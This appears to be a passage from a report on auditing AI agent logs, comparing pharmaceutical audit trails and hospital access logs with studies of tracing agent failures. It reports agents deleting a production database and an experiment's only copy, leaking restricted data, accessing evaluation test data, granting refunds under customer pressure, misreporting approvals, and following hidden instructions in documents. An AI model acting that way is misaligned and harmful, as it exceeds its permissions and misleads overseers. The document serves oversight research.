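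Suppose an analyst enters a sample's weight as 50.2 mg and later changes it to 52.0 mg. An ordinary spreadsheet would keep only the second number. Under Part 11, the system must keep both numbers, with the time of the change, so that an inspector can compare them with the balance's printout.

Buta, writing on the blog of ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, calls this clause one of the most under-implemented requirements for such systems, although it has been in force since 1997. Many teams consider it met once their software logs who changed what and when. A log entry reading "analyst changed sample weight, 14:10" would satisfy them, even though it doesn't preserve the original value of 50.2.

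The EU's counterpart is Annex 11 of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The version in force (European Commission, 2011) is softer than Part 11 in one respect, because companies need only consider an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. But it goes further than Part 11 in saying that companies should document the reason for any change to relevant data, review their trails regularly and be able to convert them to a "generally intelligible form". That phrase seems more demanding than "human readable", which a printout of `"outcome_code": 0` might satisfy.

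Under Annex 11, companies should also be able to produce printouts of batch release records that show whether anyone has changed the data since the original entry. The person who approves a batch of medicine can then see that a weight has changed, for example, without searching the audit trail.

Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector, compared electronic records from systems without a validated audit trail to notes written in pencil, "knowing that there is a rubber in the other end".

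### The draft revision and the reason for a change

The EU and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates in many countries work together, have drafted a revision of *Annex 11* that would make the audit trail more detailed. The trail would record the user's identity and role, the old and new values, and the date and time, including the time zone where that matters. When someone changes a value, the system should automatically prompt them for a reason and store the answer.

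For the sample weight, the analyst might type "misread the display". That is far more useful to a reviewer than a bare change from 50.2 to 52.0, because the reviewer can check whether the balance printed 52.0. If the balance kept no record, the reviewer has only the analyst's word. The draft therefore makes verifying the reason a key element of the review. A company could make an agent fill in the same field, but the agent would always produce a fluent answer, and the PocketOS confession showed that such an answer needs support from another record.

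Several other clauses in the draft would suit agents. Sharing an account that can change data would count as a violation of data integrity, so a refund agent could not use the same key as the shop's website. Nobody should be able to edit the trail, and switching it off should create an entry. Companies should be able to supply a complete electronic copy that inspectors can search and sort. The draft rejects "flat and locked files", so a scanned printout would not be enough.

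The draft asks for a trail of "all manual user interactions", which fits agents badly because a company might argue that a change made by an agent isn't manual. Whoever adapts this text for agents should require an entry for every change, no matter who or what made it.

None of this is in force yet. The EU and PIC/S consulted on the draft from 7 July to 7 October 2025. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations*, based on an industry conference, that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targeted the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the revision as a work in progress.

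The same consultation covered a new draft Annex 22 on AI, which says that large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. According to Paris, many respondents wanted a risk-based approach instead of a ban. If the ban stays in the final text, drug makers will have to keep agents based on these models away from the records that have the strictest protection under Annex 11.

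### Review by exception

The draft of Annex 11 says that reading every entry in an audit trail may not be effective, and recommends reviews that target the riskiest changes. Drug makers often call this approach review by exception. Software compares the entries with set limits or expected steps, and a person reads only those that depart from them.

For example, a batch might produce 5,000 entries, most of them sign-ins and routine readings. The software might pick out 50, including every changed test result, every repeated test and every altered alarm limit. A reviewer could check the reasons for those 50 in a morning, but would probably stop paying attention long before the end if they had to read all 5,000.

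The draft adds that the reviewer should not be directly involved in the work under review, and that the review should normally happen before the company releases the batch, unless the company can justify the risk of finding a problem later. Once patients have taken a medicine, the company can't correct its mistake by editing a record. An agent's payments or deletions can be just as hard to reverse, so a company that reviews its agent's log every quarter may learn about a problem too late to do anything about it.

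Review by exception depends on someone choosing the right exceptions. Under the draft, reviewers should also look for omissions, which are especially hard to catch because a test that nobody entered leaves no row for the software to flag. To find them, the reviewer needs a separate list of the tests that should have taken place.

### Warning letters about audit trails

*FDA Warning Letter on missing Audit Trails and Raw Data Review* describes such an omission at a plant where operators checked filters for leaks. They recorded and printed only the tests that the filters passed, so anyone who relied on the printouts would have seen no failures. An FDA inspector watched them do this on several days. The production and quality departments should have reviewed the raw electronic data and the audit trails, but had not.

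The company accepted the finding and promised a full review of the trails on its production equipment. The FDA considered that response inadequate.

A similar problem appeared at Fareva Amboise, a French company that received an FDA warning letter on 10 April 2026. According to *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion and*, readings in the plant's Grade A area, the cleanest zone in sterile manufacturing, had repeatedly exceeded the limit at which the company must act. The company had rerun the tests, kept only the results that showed no problem, and could not produce the original printouts. Employees could freely change the system's date and alarm limits, and an outside vendor had deleted all existing electronic data during a calibration, with no backup. Among other things, the FDA asked the company to explain how it reviews audit trails.

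In October 2019 an inspector noticed that the Shriram Institute, an Indian testing laboratory, had switched on the audit trail for its chromatography instruments, which measure the substances in a sample, only a few days before the visit. After an inspection in 2016, the laboratory had promised in writing to install audit trails, according to *Audit Trail in the Centre of an FDA Warning Letter*. Its remedy this time was to have a technician inspect the equipment routinely. The FDA asked which specific controls would keep the trails running.

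A company could easily play the same trick on an auditor of agents by switching on content capture the week before an audit and then showing a complete trace. Asking for the oldest trace with captured content as well as a recent one would expose this in minutes.

In another letter, reproduced in Ofni Systems' *No Audit Trail*, the FDA objected that a company could delete its laboratory data and had neither enabled nor reviewed its audit trails. In an April 2026 letter, the FDA (2026) told a company to submit its procedures for audit-trail review and to have a second qualified person check each quality-control test.

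Letters like these show that the FDA expects companies to have these controls in place. It objected when they were missing, even though none of these accounts mentions an injured patient. The letters don't show how common unreviewed trails are, since the FDA sends them only to companies where it has found serious problems. Companies that run agents rarely face a regulator of this kind, so many won't discover that nobody has been reading the log until they need it.

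### Hospital access logs

Unlike the plant with the missing filter tests, hospitals have systems that record nearly everything, but a reader can't tell which entries matter.

The main US law on health privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA. Its security rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) summarises this as a duty to keep logs of who accessed a patient's record, what they did and when. Patients also have a right to ask for an account of disclosures of their health information. In 2011 the US health department proposed extending this right to a report naming everyone who had accessed their electronic record, but the proposal does not seem to have become a final rule.

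*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) studied the access log of CareWeb, the record system at the University of Michigan Health System. One week's log contained about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff members to the records of 124,000 patients, or roughly 36 accesses per patient. At ten seconds per entry, a reviewer would need about 12,500 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, to review that week's log.

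Even then, the reviewer would often have to guess why someone opened a file. An entry contains the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing laboratory reports. If a radiologist opened Alice's file at 5:09, the entry would be the same whether he was examining her X-ray or looking up a neighbour.

Permission to open a record doesn't show that someone had a reason to open it, either. Strict access rules can endanger patients if a doctor can't open a record in an emergency, and they are hard to maintain when residents and medical students change departments as often as once a week. Hospitals therefore let far more people open a record than have a reason to, and rely on the log to catch misuse afterwards. According to Fabbri and LeFevre, staff often examined the log only after a complaint, or monitored the records of famous patients. In 2008, for instance, hospital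 employees looked at Britney Spears's record without a proper reason.

An agent with a powerful token is in a similar position. The token that Cursor used on PocketOS's database permitted the deletion, so a log entry confirming that the token was valid would not have helped an auditor judge whether the deletion was proper.

### From a log entry to a sentence

Some systems can require staff to type a reason each time they open a record. Fabbri and LeFevre considered this but judged it too burdensome, so they looked for the reason elsewhere in the hospital's database. They illustrate the method with an invented patient, Alice, whose log shows that a Dr. Dave opened her record.

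| Record | Date and time | Member of staff | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log, entry L116 | 3 January 2010, 11:22:43 | Dr. Dave | Alice |
| Appointments | 3 January 2010 | Dr. Dave | Alice |

The software takes the patient, Alice, from the log entry, finds her appointment and checks whether the doctor named in it is the person who opened her record. Dr. Dave is both, so the software fills in a standard sentence: "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave on 3 January 2010." Alice could understand that sentence on a patient website without any knowledge of databases.

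Fabbri and LeFevre call each such pattern an explanation template. Someone approves it once, and the software applies it to every entry that fits. The chain must connect the patient to the particular person who opened the record. "Alice had an appointment with someone" doesn't explain why Dr. Dave opened her record, so it would not count.

Longer chains can explain accesses by colleagues. A nurse with whom Alice had no appointment opened her record an hour before the doctor did. The software can link the nurse to Alice through the doctor if the database shows that the nurse and doctor work together, but hospitals often don't record that. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred these working relationships from the log. Two staff members count as closely linked if they open many of the same records, especially records that few other people open. Grouping staff this way produced realistic-looking teams,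 including one around the cancer centre and one for psychiatric care. The psychiatric group included medical students who were presumably on a placement there that week.

### How many accesses the method explained

Fabbri and LeFevre explained more than 94% of accesses, a figure that later work often repeats. The more detailed results are less impressive.

| Accesses tested | Links used | Share explained |
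|---|---|---|
| All, whole week | Appointment, visit or document with that person, or an earlier access by them | 90% |
| First accesses only, whole week | Appointment, visit or document with that person | About 11% |
| First accesses, seventh day | Shortest chains, with laboratory, medication and radiology orders added | About 34% |
| First accesses, seventh day | Longer chains that include the inferred teams | 73% |
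| All, seventh day | Appointments, visits, documents, earlier accesses and the inferred teams | Over 94% |

Most entries in the log were repeat accesses, in which someone opened a record they had opened before. The method treats the earlier access as the explanation for the later one. If an employee looked up her neighbour on Monday without any reason and again on Tuesday, the second access would count as explained. A reviewer could still catch her through the first access, but the neighbour, reading his own list, would see Tuesday's access explained only by Monday's unjustified one.

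The first accesses are therefore a better test. Direct links explained only about a ninth of them, mainly because an appointment names the doctor but not the nurses, although some of these first accesses were probably repeats of accesses from before the week began. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology orders raised the share of first accesses that the shortest chains explained on the seventh day from 13% to 34%. The hospital already held this information, and the researchers only had to ask for it.

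The inferred teams helped even more, but they are weaker evidence than an appointment, which a doctor doesn't create by opening the record. The teams are inferred from the access log itself, so if five colleagues regularly looked up the same celebrities, the software might well classify them as a team.

To measure how often the method explained accesses it shouldn't have, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake entries, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. When the software used the broadest inferred teams and linked them only to appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the first accesses it explained were real. Adding the other orders lowered the figure to 66%, or about one fake access explained for every two real ones.

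Real snooping would probably be harder to detect than these fake accesses, because people look up relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who may well be patients on their own ward. The log had no labels for known misuse, and the researchers couldn't identify anyone in it, so the study gives no estimate of how many snoops the method would catch.

The method greatly reduces the number of accesses to review, but if 94% of a week's accesses have an explanation, about 270,000 don't. That is still too many for a compliance office to review, though most of them are probably innocent too. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included the nurses who help with intravenous lines, the anaesthetists and the staff who manage health records. They work all over the hospital, and the data didn't record why each of them had dealt with a particular patient. A hospital that started recording requests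 for intravenous lines would be able to explain many of these accesses. Patients could report to the compliance office any remaining accesses they found suspicious.

### Whether the log matches what people did

A log can also mislead someone who reads it correctly. If a doctor opens a record at 10:16 and the next entry is at 10:40, she may have studied it for 24 minutes or left the room after one. Researchers have to watch staff and compare their observations with the log to find out how well log times measure work.

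*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* cites a 2020 review by Rule and colleagues, which found that researchers were increasingly using audit logs to study clinical work, but that many studies lacked standard measures and the context needed to interpret an access. Until researchers agree on standard measures, auditors should be careful with any claim about how long someone spent on a record. An agent's log is easier to interpret because it can contain the exact text the model received, but it doesn't show which part of that text influenced the action.

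It is also unclear how well patients or privacy officers understand these records. Fabbri and LeFevre wanted explanations that people could easily interpret, and they required each one to either explain an access or not, because they thought probabilities would confuse readers. Their experiments measured how many accesses the software could explain, but didn't test whether patients or compliance staff understood the explanations. "Nurse Nick works with Dr. Dave, and Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave" seems clear, but a patient might still wonder why Nick needed to see her psychiatric notes.

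### Finding a reason outside the agent's log

Companies could use the same method on agents by matching each important action to a record that the agent didn't write. PocketOS could have required an approved request, in a separate system, for every deletion of live data. Software that compared Railway's log with those requests would then have found none for the volumeDelete command, because nobody had asked for a deletion. An auditor could have seen that something was wrong without the agent's confession or transcript.

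The matching record has to be independent of the agent. If an agent can open a request and then carry it out, a match shows only that the agent's action was consistent with its own request. The company should check who can write to the system that holds these records before using them to explain accesses.

A match also doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. The €1,950 refund was for a real order, and the customer had asked for it, so the software could have explained it as "the agent refunded this order because the customer requested a refund." If the shop's staff reviewed only unexplained refunds, they would not have looked at this one. They would need to check the amount against the €200 limit separately.

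A plausible reason may not be the real one. Dr. Dave might open Alice's record out of curiosity a week after her appointment. The basic template in Fabbri and LeFevre's paper compares the patient and the doctor but not the dates, so the appointment would still explain the access. A two-day limit would catch this, but not a search out of curiosity on the day of the appointment. Similarly, an agent might issue a refund because of a hidden instruction in an attachment, and the customer's order would still make the refund look justified. "Supporting record" would therefore be a more accurate label for the field than "reason".

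Even conscientious reviewers can miss a pattern when they check decisions one at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug maker with an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved every rating because each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it noticed that one site had never received a high rating. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model rated problems low or medium when words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of those problems should have been rated high. A review by exception would probably have missed them, because no single rating looked unusual.

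## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure in an agent trace

Someone investigating an agent's failure may know only that the result was bad and has to work out which step in the trace caused it, whereas a reviewer of a drug maker's audit trail usually knows what to look for, such as a changed weight or a repeated test. In studies since 2025, experts needed about half an hour per trace and were often unsure of the answer. In a large 2026 test, the best AI model named the right step in fewer than a third of runs. AI models do much better when they have a specific claim to check or a record of where each piece of information came from.

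### Who&When and TRAIL

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 labelled failures by teams of AI agents. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Software assembled most of the teams, and their runs had at most ten steps. The other runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and had up to 130 steps.

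Three experts on AI agents labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step containing the "decisive error". A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the rest of the run then proceeded correctly. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

The labelling took the experts 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. When an agent searched the web and found no answer, the experts had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about between 15% and 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed those until they agreed.

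Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same steps in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly narrowing the log to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the responsible agent, and was correct in 53.5% of cases. Reading one step at a time was best for identifying the step, but was correct in only 14.2% of cases, when random guessing would have averaged 11.6%.

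Accuracy was close to zero on the longest runs. When an answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct, the whole-log method reached 43% on Magentic-One's runs. An auditor could use such an answer to decide where to start reading, but couldn't cite it as the cause. The methods were more useful across many runs. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents had caused the most failures, which might be enough for a regulator looking for a product's weakest component.

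*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used 148 OpenTelemetry traces from research and coding agents. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked every error they found, 841 in total, instead of a single decisive one. They spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours per trace.

The checkers changed about 5% of the spans they reviewed, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. Labels made independently by two people would be stronger evidence, because a checker who starts from someone else's label may be inclined to accept it. The annotators also didn't verify any information from outside the trace, so they would have missed that the policy page in the refund run was outdated.

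The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the location and the type of an error with 18% accuracy on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces. Length was part of the problem, since the coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and were too long for three of the eight models to process. Gemini scored 55% for location alone on the research traces, but *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that this score is the share of the model's flagged spans that the annotators had also flagged. The score therefore doesn't penalize missed errors, which an auditor would care about at least as much.

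### Results with 2026 models

Results on Who&When have improved since then. *FALAT* (June 2026) describes a method that searches for the decisive step by following the dependencies between steps, and compares it with models working alone.

| Reader | Exact step found, automatically built teams | Exact step found, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
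| Claude Sonnet 4, the best model working alone in the 2026 comparison | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| Dependency-guided search (2026) | 46.0% | 29.1% |

Larger models don't reliably do better. In October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reported that commercial models were only modestly better on the long runs than much smaller models that anyone can download.

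*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. Its benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 runs, mostly of agents fixing software or working in a computer terminal. The runs average around 30 steps, and the longest have 200. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on the step with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for such a difficult judgement, but two careful people still sometimes blamed different steps.

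Six AI models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to find the first mistake. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on the software runs and 32.3% on the terminal runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model tended either to flag good runs as failures or to miss bad ones. Models released since September may do better.

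Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger models. It also worked on scientific tasks that weren't in its training data. A company could perhaps train a similar model on its own agents' failures, but someone would have to label them first. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step may require considerable knowledge of the field.

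### Why the decisive step is hard to find

An agent can go wrong without recording an error, as the refund trace showed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls this failing silently. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct on its own, so an auditor who started there would see no sign of the failure.

Errors that are easy to see often result from earlier ones. In the software runs, steps were wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Rejected commands and other faulty actions were the most common kind of error, but only 35% of them were new errors. The rest resulted from an earlier error, such as a false belief about which version of a tool was installed.

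Some runs caused harm and still counted as successes. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved, so a company that investigates only failed runs would never examine it. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in total, three quarters of them irreversible, and a simple text search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of them.

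A failed run may also have no single decisive step. Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of the failed runs, because the failure had built up gradually. Any single cause an auditor names for such a run will be arbitrary.

Even when there is a turning point, the answer depends on the definition of a mistake. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. By that standard, the refund run probably contains no mistake, because €1,950 was below the only limit the agent had seen. Under the Who&When definition, an expert could blame the policy search, since a better search would have found the current page and changed the outcome. Both answers are correct under their own definitions, so a court deciding who bears the loss would want to know which one an expert witness had used.

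The Who&When definition is a good test of cause in principle, but the experts applied it by reading the log and judging what would have happened. The definition also assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right, but an agent that received the current policy page might still misread it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that finding the cause requires making the change and running the agent again.

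In the refund case, an investigator would restore the agent's context from just before the policy search, supply the current policy page and let the agent continue with a simulated payment tool. They would do this perhaps 20 times, because a model's output varies, and then another 20 times with the old page. If the agent asked for approval in 19 of the runs with the current page and in almost none with the old page, the old page very probably caused the failure. This test is possible only if the log records the full context and the exact model version, and the provider still offers that model.

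Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, did something similar in simulated companies staffed by agents. In one company, agents passed restricted information to someone not allowed to see it in 70 of 90 runs. The researchers attributed the leaks to a delegated request that didn't carry the original requester's permissions. After they changed the software to include those permissions, none of 20 new runs leaked anything. The 90 runs used ten models and the 20 used only one setup, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the rerun supports the diagnosis better than another reading of the trace would.

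### Changing the record

Part of the difficulty comes from what the traces contain. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) ran 240 agent tasks and inserted a fault into half of them. The faults included hidden instructions in a document, a summary that dropped one of the user's conditions, and an approval that the agent used twice. Software then used different kinds of record to trace each failure to the step where the fault entered.

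| Record available | Correct step found |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| The researchers' full record | 98.3% |
| Full record without the origin of each piece of text | 48.3% |
| Full record without approvals and saved system states | 65.0% |
| Full record without what each rewrite removed | 83.3% |

The 98.3% overstates how well the full record works, because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the record to catch them. A fault they didn't foresee might not show up in the record. The lower rows are more informative because they show how much each kind of information contributed. Removing the origin of each piece of text lowered the score the most, and a default OpenTelemetry trace doesn't include that origin.

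Other designs keep the existing record and reorganise it for the reader. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) designed *LEDGER* around the way people review work, which is to take a claim and ask what supports it. LEDGER copies the session of an unmodified coding agent and keeps every message, tool call and result as a trace record. A second AI model groups these records into units of work and phases, and draws labelled links between them. For example, a link can show that a command *produces* a table, that a test run checks a changed file, or that a table *supports* a claim. The reviewer clicks on the final claim and follows the links back to the original records.

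Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that the tests had passed. The links led to two separate test runs. The first checked the function's main behaviour. The agent later noticed that the function didn't handle missing data properly, fixed it and tested again. It didn't distinguish between the two runs in its final message. In the other session, the agent analysed air-quality readings and reported a daily pattern. A reviewer could follow that pattern back through the plot and tables to the script, including a first attempt that had crashed.

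LEDGER's designers ran these demonstrations themselves and didn't test whether other people find errors faster with it. They warn that the second model can group records wrongly or draw a wrong link, so they keep the original records one click away. A correct link can also lead to bad evidence, such as the refund agent's outdated policy page.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a different approach, called AgentRx. One model writes conditions that a correct run should satisfy and tests each step against them. A second model then judges the test results instead of the raw trace. The conditions, like a guardrail's limit, would have to come from the rules in force.

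Several research groups also draw agents' reasoning or actions as diagrams. Kim and colleagues consider Graph of Trace the closest to their own system. It shows a scientific agent's steps as a graph that grows while the agent works. They say it relies on the agent to report those steps itself, which is a serious weakness in evidence. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, an AI model that used a graph of the connections between agents, tools and documents read 22% fewer tokens than one without it, and still found all 44 failures the researchers had planted. This result doesn't show whether the graph would also help a compliance officer.

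### Scientists with an audit agent

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested people. The paper's system of AI agents, also called DiscoveryAgent, carries out research projects over many rounds and saves every query, result and version of the code. A separate "audit agent" can read these records. A scientist can ask it why the system ran an analysis or what evidence supports a claim, and can have it reproduce a result.

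The researchers planted false claims in DiscoveryAgent's records and had the audit agent look for them. It scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that is high only if the agent finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. In a separate study, people reviewed research that contained planted errors. Some had only the paper and the code, while others could also use the audit agent. Findings from reviewers who had the agent were nine times as likely to match a planted error. Scientists who worked with an audit agent also found 14 times as many valid errors in total as those who reviewed by hand.

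These gains are the largest in any of these experiments, but the comparison favours the audit agent. It had the saved history of the project, while the reviewers in the other group had only the paper and the code. Some of the improvement may come from the better record rather than the AI. A third group with the full history but no AI would have separated the two effects. Ratios also don't show how many errors each group missed. If reviewers working by hand find one error in fifty, a reviewer who finds 14 times as many still misses 36.

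The 96.5% is much higher than the 27% to 32% on TRAVERSE, but the tasks are different. A planted false claim contradicts something in the record, so the audit agent can find it by checking each claim. A model searching for the first mistake has no such claims to check, so it must judge every decision in the run. Auditors will do better if they can turn their question into a claim to check.

The participants were scientists reviewing scientific work. The result is therefore weak evidence about compliance officers or judges, who may not recognise a faulty analysis even when an audit agent points to it.

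The audit agent also caught a real problem in one project, where DiscoveryAgent had gained access to the test data meant for its final evaluation, which could have inflated its score. The team used the saved history to find the round when this happened, went back to an earlier state, blocked the access and repeated the work.

### AI judges for specific questions

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* includes a larger-scale case study of AI reading logs. It uses an existing test in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff, with simulated customers and a written policy. The researchers ran 13 models on the test and used two others, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read the logs and judge whether each result should count as correct. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

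Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy given to the agents. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts from 21% to 40%. Many of the recorded failures were therefore not the agents' fault, and an investigator who trusted the failure label would have searched the trace for a mistake that wasn't there. Another research team had independently found many of the same faults, which makes the result more credible.

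The researchers also had an AI judge look for runs in which a customer had talked the agent into a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy didn't allow. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores on the test. An auditor of the shop's refund agent could search its logs the same way, because ordinary software can list every refund above €200 but can't detect whether a customer pressured the agent.

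The AI judge may be as unreliable as the agent it examines, in which case someone must check the judge. The paper argues that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is convincing for a question like the one about pressure from customers, but much less so for an open question such as "what went wrong here?", which the models in TRAVERSE usually got wrong.

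The paper also recommends checking the judge against human labels. This requires writing down exactly what counts as the behaviour and having people label a sample of logs that nobody used while writing that definition. Comparing their labels with the judge's shows how many of the judge's findings are false alarms and how many real cases it misses. Missed cases matter more for rare disasters such as a deleted database, because a person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms.

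### Findings with citations

Ma and colleagues tried to make an AI auditor's findings easier to check. The auditor receives the record of a run and the organisation's policies, including any that the agents never opened. For each problem, it must name the point where things went wrong, describe how the problem spread, state which rule the agents broke, and cite the steps that show this. A program checks that every cited step exists in the record. The cited steps are then assessed separately to see whether they support the finding. If they don't establish a violation, the finding counts only as a lead.

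The test used 100 runs, 44 of which contained a planted failure. With the strict format, GPT-5.6 Sol found all 44, and the citations checked out for 80 of its 81 findings. When the same model wrote an ordinary free-text report, it found 43, but only 42 of its 87 findings had citations that led to the right kind of entry. The strict format therefore improved detection only slightly but made the findings much easier to check. An auditor who received the free-text report would have had to search the trace for the basis of about half the findings.

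The auditor then read 100 traces that other researchers had collected from seven agent systems. It reported 29 findings with 95 pieces of evidence, and every piece matched a step and a word-for-word quotation in the trace. This rules out invented quotations, a well-known weakness of language models, but doesn't establish that the 29 diagnoses were right.

An AI reader can cite real evidence and still reach a wrong conclusion. For example, one that hasn't seen the shop's current rules might report that "the agent refunded €1,950, which was within the €2,000 limit", and cite the payment and the policy page. Both entries exist and contain those figures, but the limit in force was €200. Ma and colleagues reduce this risk by giving their auditor the organisation's own documents, and the shop would need to do the same.

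Citations also can't show what a report leaves out. With the same strict format, Grok 4.20 found only 18 of the 44 planted failures. A person checking its report would have found most of the citations correct and might have concluded that the other runs were fine. False alarms are the opposite problem. GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least one problem in 33 of the 56 runs without a planted failure. Some of these were probably real problems that nobody had planned, but a person has to check which ones.

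### What summaries lose

Most auditors will read a summary of a trace first, since few people will read 600,000 tokens. Another of Ma and colleagues' simulations shows how a summary can mislead without containing an obvious error. Agents in a sales team summarised a meeting, updated the customer database, prepared a forecast and emailed the customer about a discount. In one run, a finance manager had said in the meeting that he was inclined to support 18%, but the pricing committee hadn't approved it. The agents left that caveat out of the summary, recorded the request as reviewed in the database, and told the customer that the discount was approved.

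Of 146 first summaries, 137 misstated how settled or certain something was, while only 3 misstated the decision itself. By the end, 38 of 150 runs had produced a customer email that wrongly stated whether the discount had been approved or submitted. The simulation covered only one kind of deal, and the summaries were of sales discussions, not agent logs. But log summaries also have to preserve how settled or certain something was. For example, "the agent checked the refund policy" and "the agent read an undated page that described itself as the refund policy" could summarise the same span, but only the second would lead an auditor to ask for the date.

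An AI reader still saves a lot of time. At the 27 minutes per failure that the Who&When experts needed, one person would take 45 hours to work through 100 traces. If an AI reader produced 29 findings and each took ten minutes to check, the work would take about five hours. The auditor saves this time by not reading the other traces, so any failures the AI reader missed will be in those. An auditor can limit that risk by reading a random sample of the traces without findings. If the sample has 30 traces and none contains a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the remaining traces without findings contain one. Reading the sample takes about 14 more hours, which brings the total to about 19 hours, less than half of the original 45.

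### Practising auditors and regulators

None of these studies measured how well a practising auditor, a market-surveillance official or a judge could explain a failure from a trace. Most participants were specialists. Experts on AI agents labelled Who&When, annotators with a background in software engineering and debugging labelled TRAIL, and scientists reviewed DiscoveryAgent's work. LEDGER's designers demonstrated it themselves, and Ma and colleagues tested AI auditors. The study of a bank's purchasing records was closer to audit practice, but it used ledger data and researchers did the analysis.

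It is therefore unknown whether non-engineers would do better with a span tree, a graph like LEDGER's or a one-page summary with citations. They might well be faster but more often wrong with the summary, because they would have less reason to open the raw entries. A fairly small experiment could test this. Twenty auditors could each examine ten traces and answer the six audit questions about each, with every trace appearing in all three forms across the group. At half an hour per trace, this would take 100 hours in total. Some summaries should include a deliberately false claim with a genuine citation, so that the researchers can count how many auditors notice the error.

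## Proposed record formats and a worked example

In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, software found the source of far more failures when the record included approvals and the origin of each piece of text. Several proposals from 2026 would include this information in agents' logs from the start. The most fully specified proposal would still hide the refund's amount from an auditor, and none has a field for whether anyone can undo an agent's action. A record that combines parts of these proposals shows the €1,950 error on a single page.

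### The Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log format for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted it, and the IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream. The second version is dated 19 August and expires in February 2027.

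Every entry must contain twelve fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| record_id | A unique identifier for the entry |
| timestamp | When the event occurred |
| agent_id, agent_version | Which agent acted, and which version of its software |
| session_id | Which run the entry belongs to |
| action_type | One of seven types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error, or a lifecycle event such as the start of a run |
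| action_detail | Details that depend on the type |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| trust_level | How firmly the agent's identity has been verified, from L0 to L4 |
| record_phase | Whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| parent_record_id, prev_hash | The identifier and fingerprint of the previous entry |

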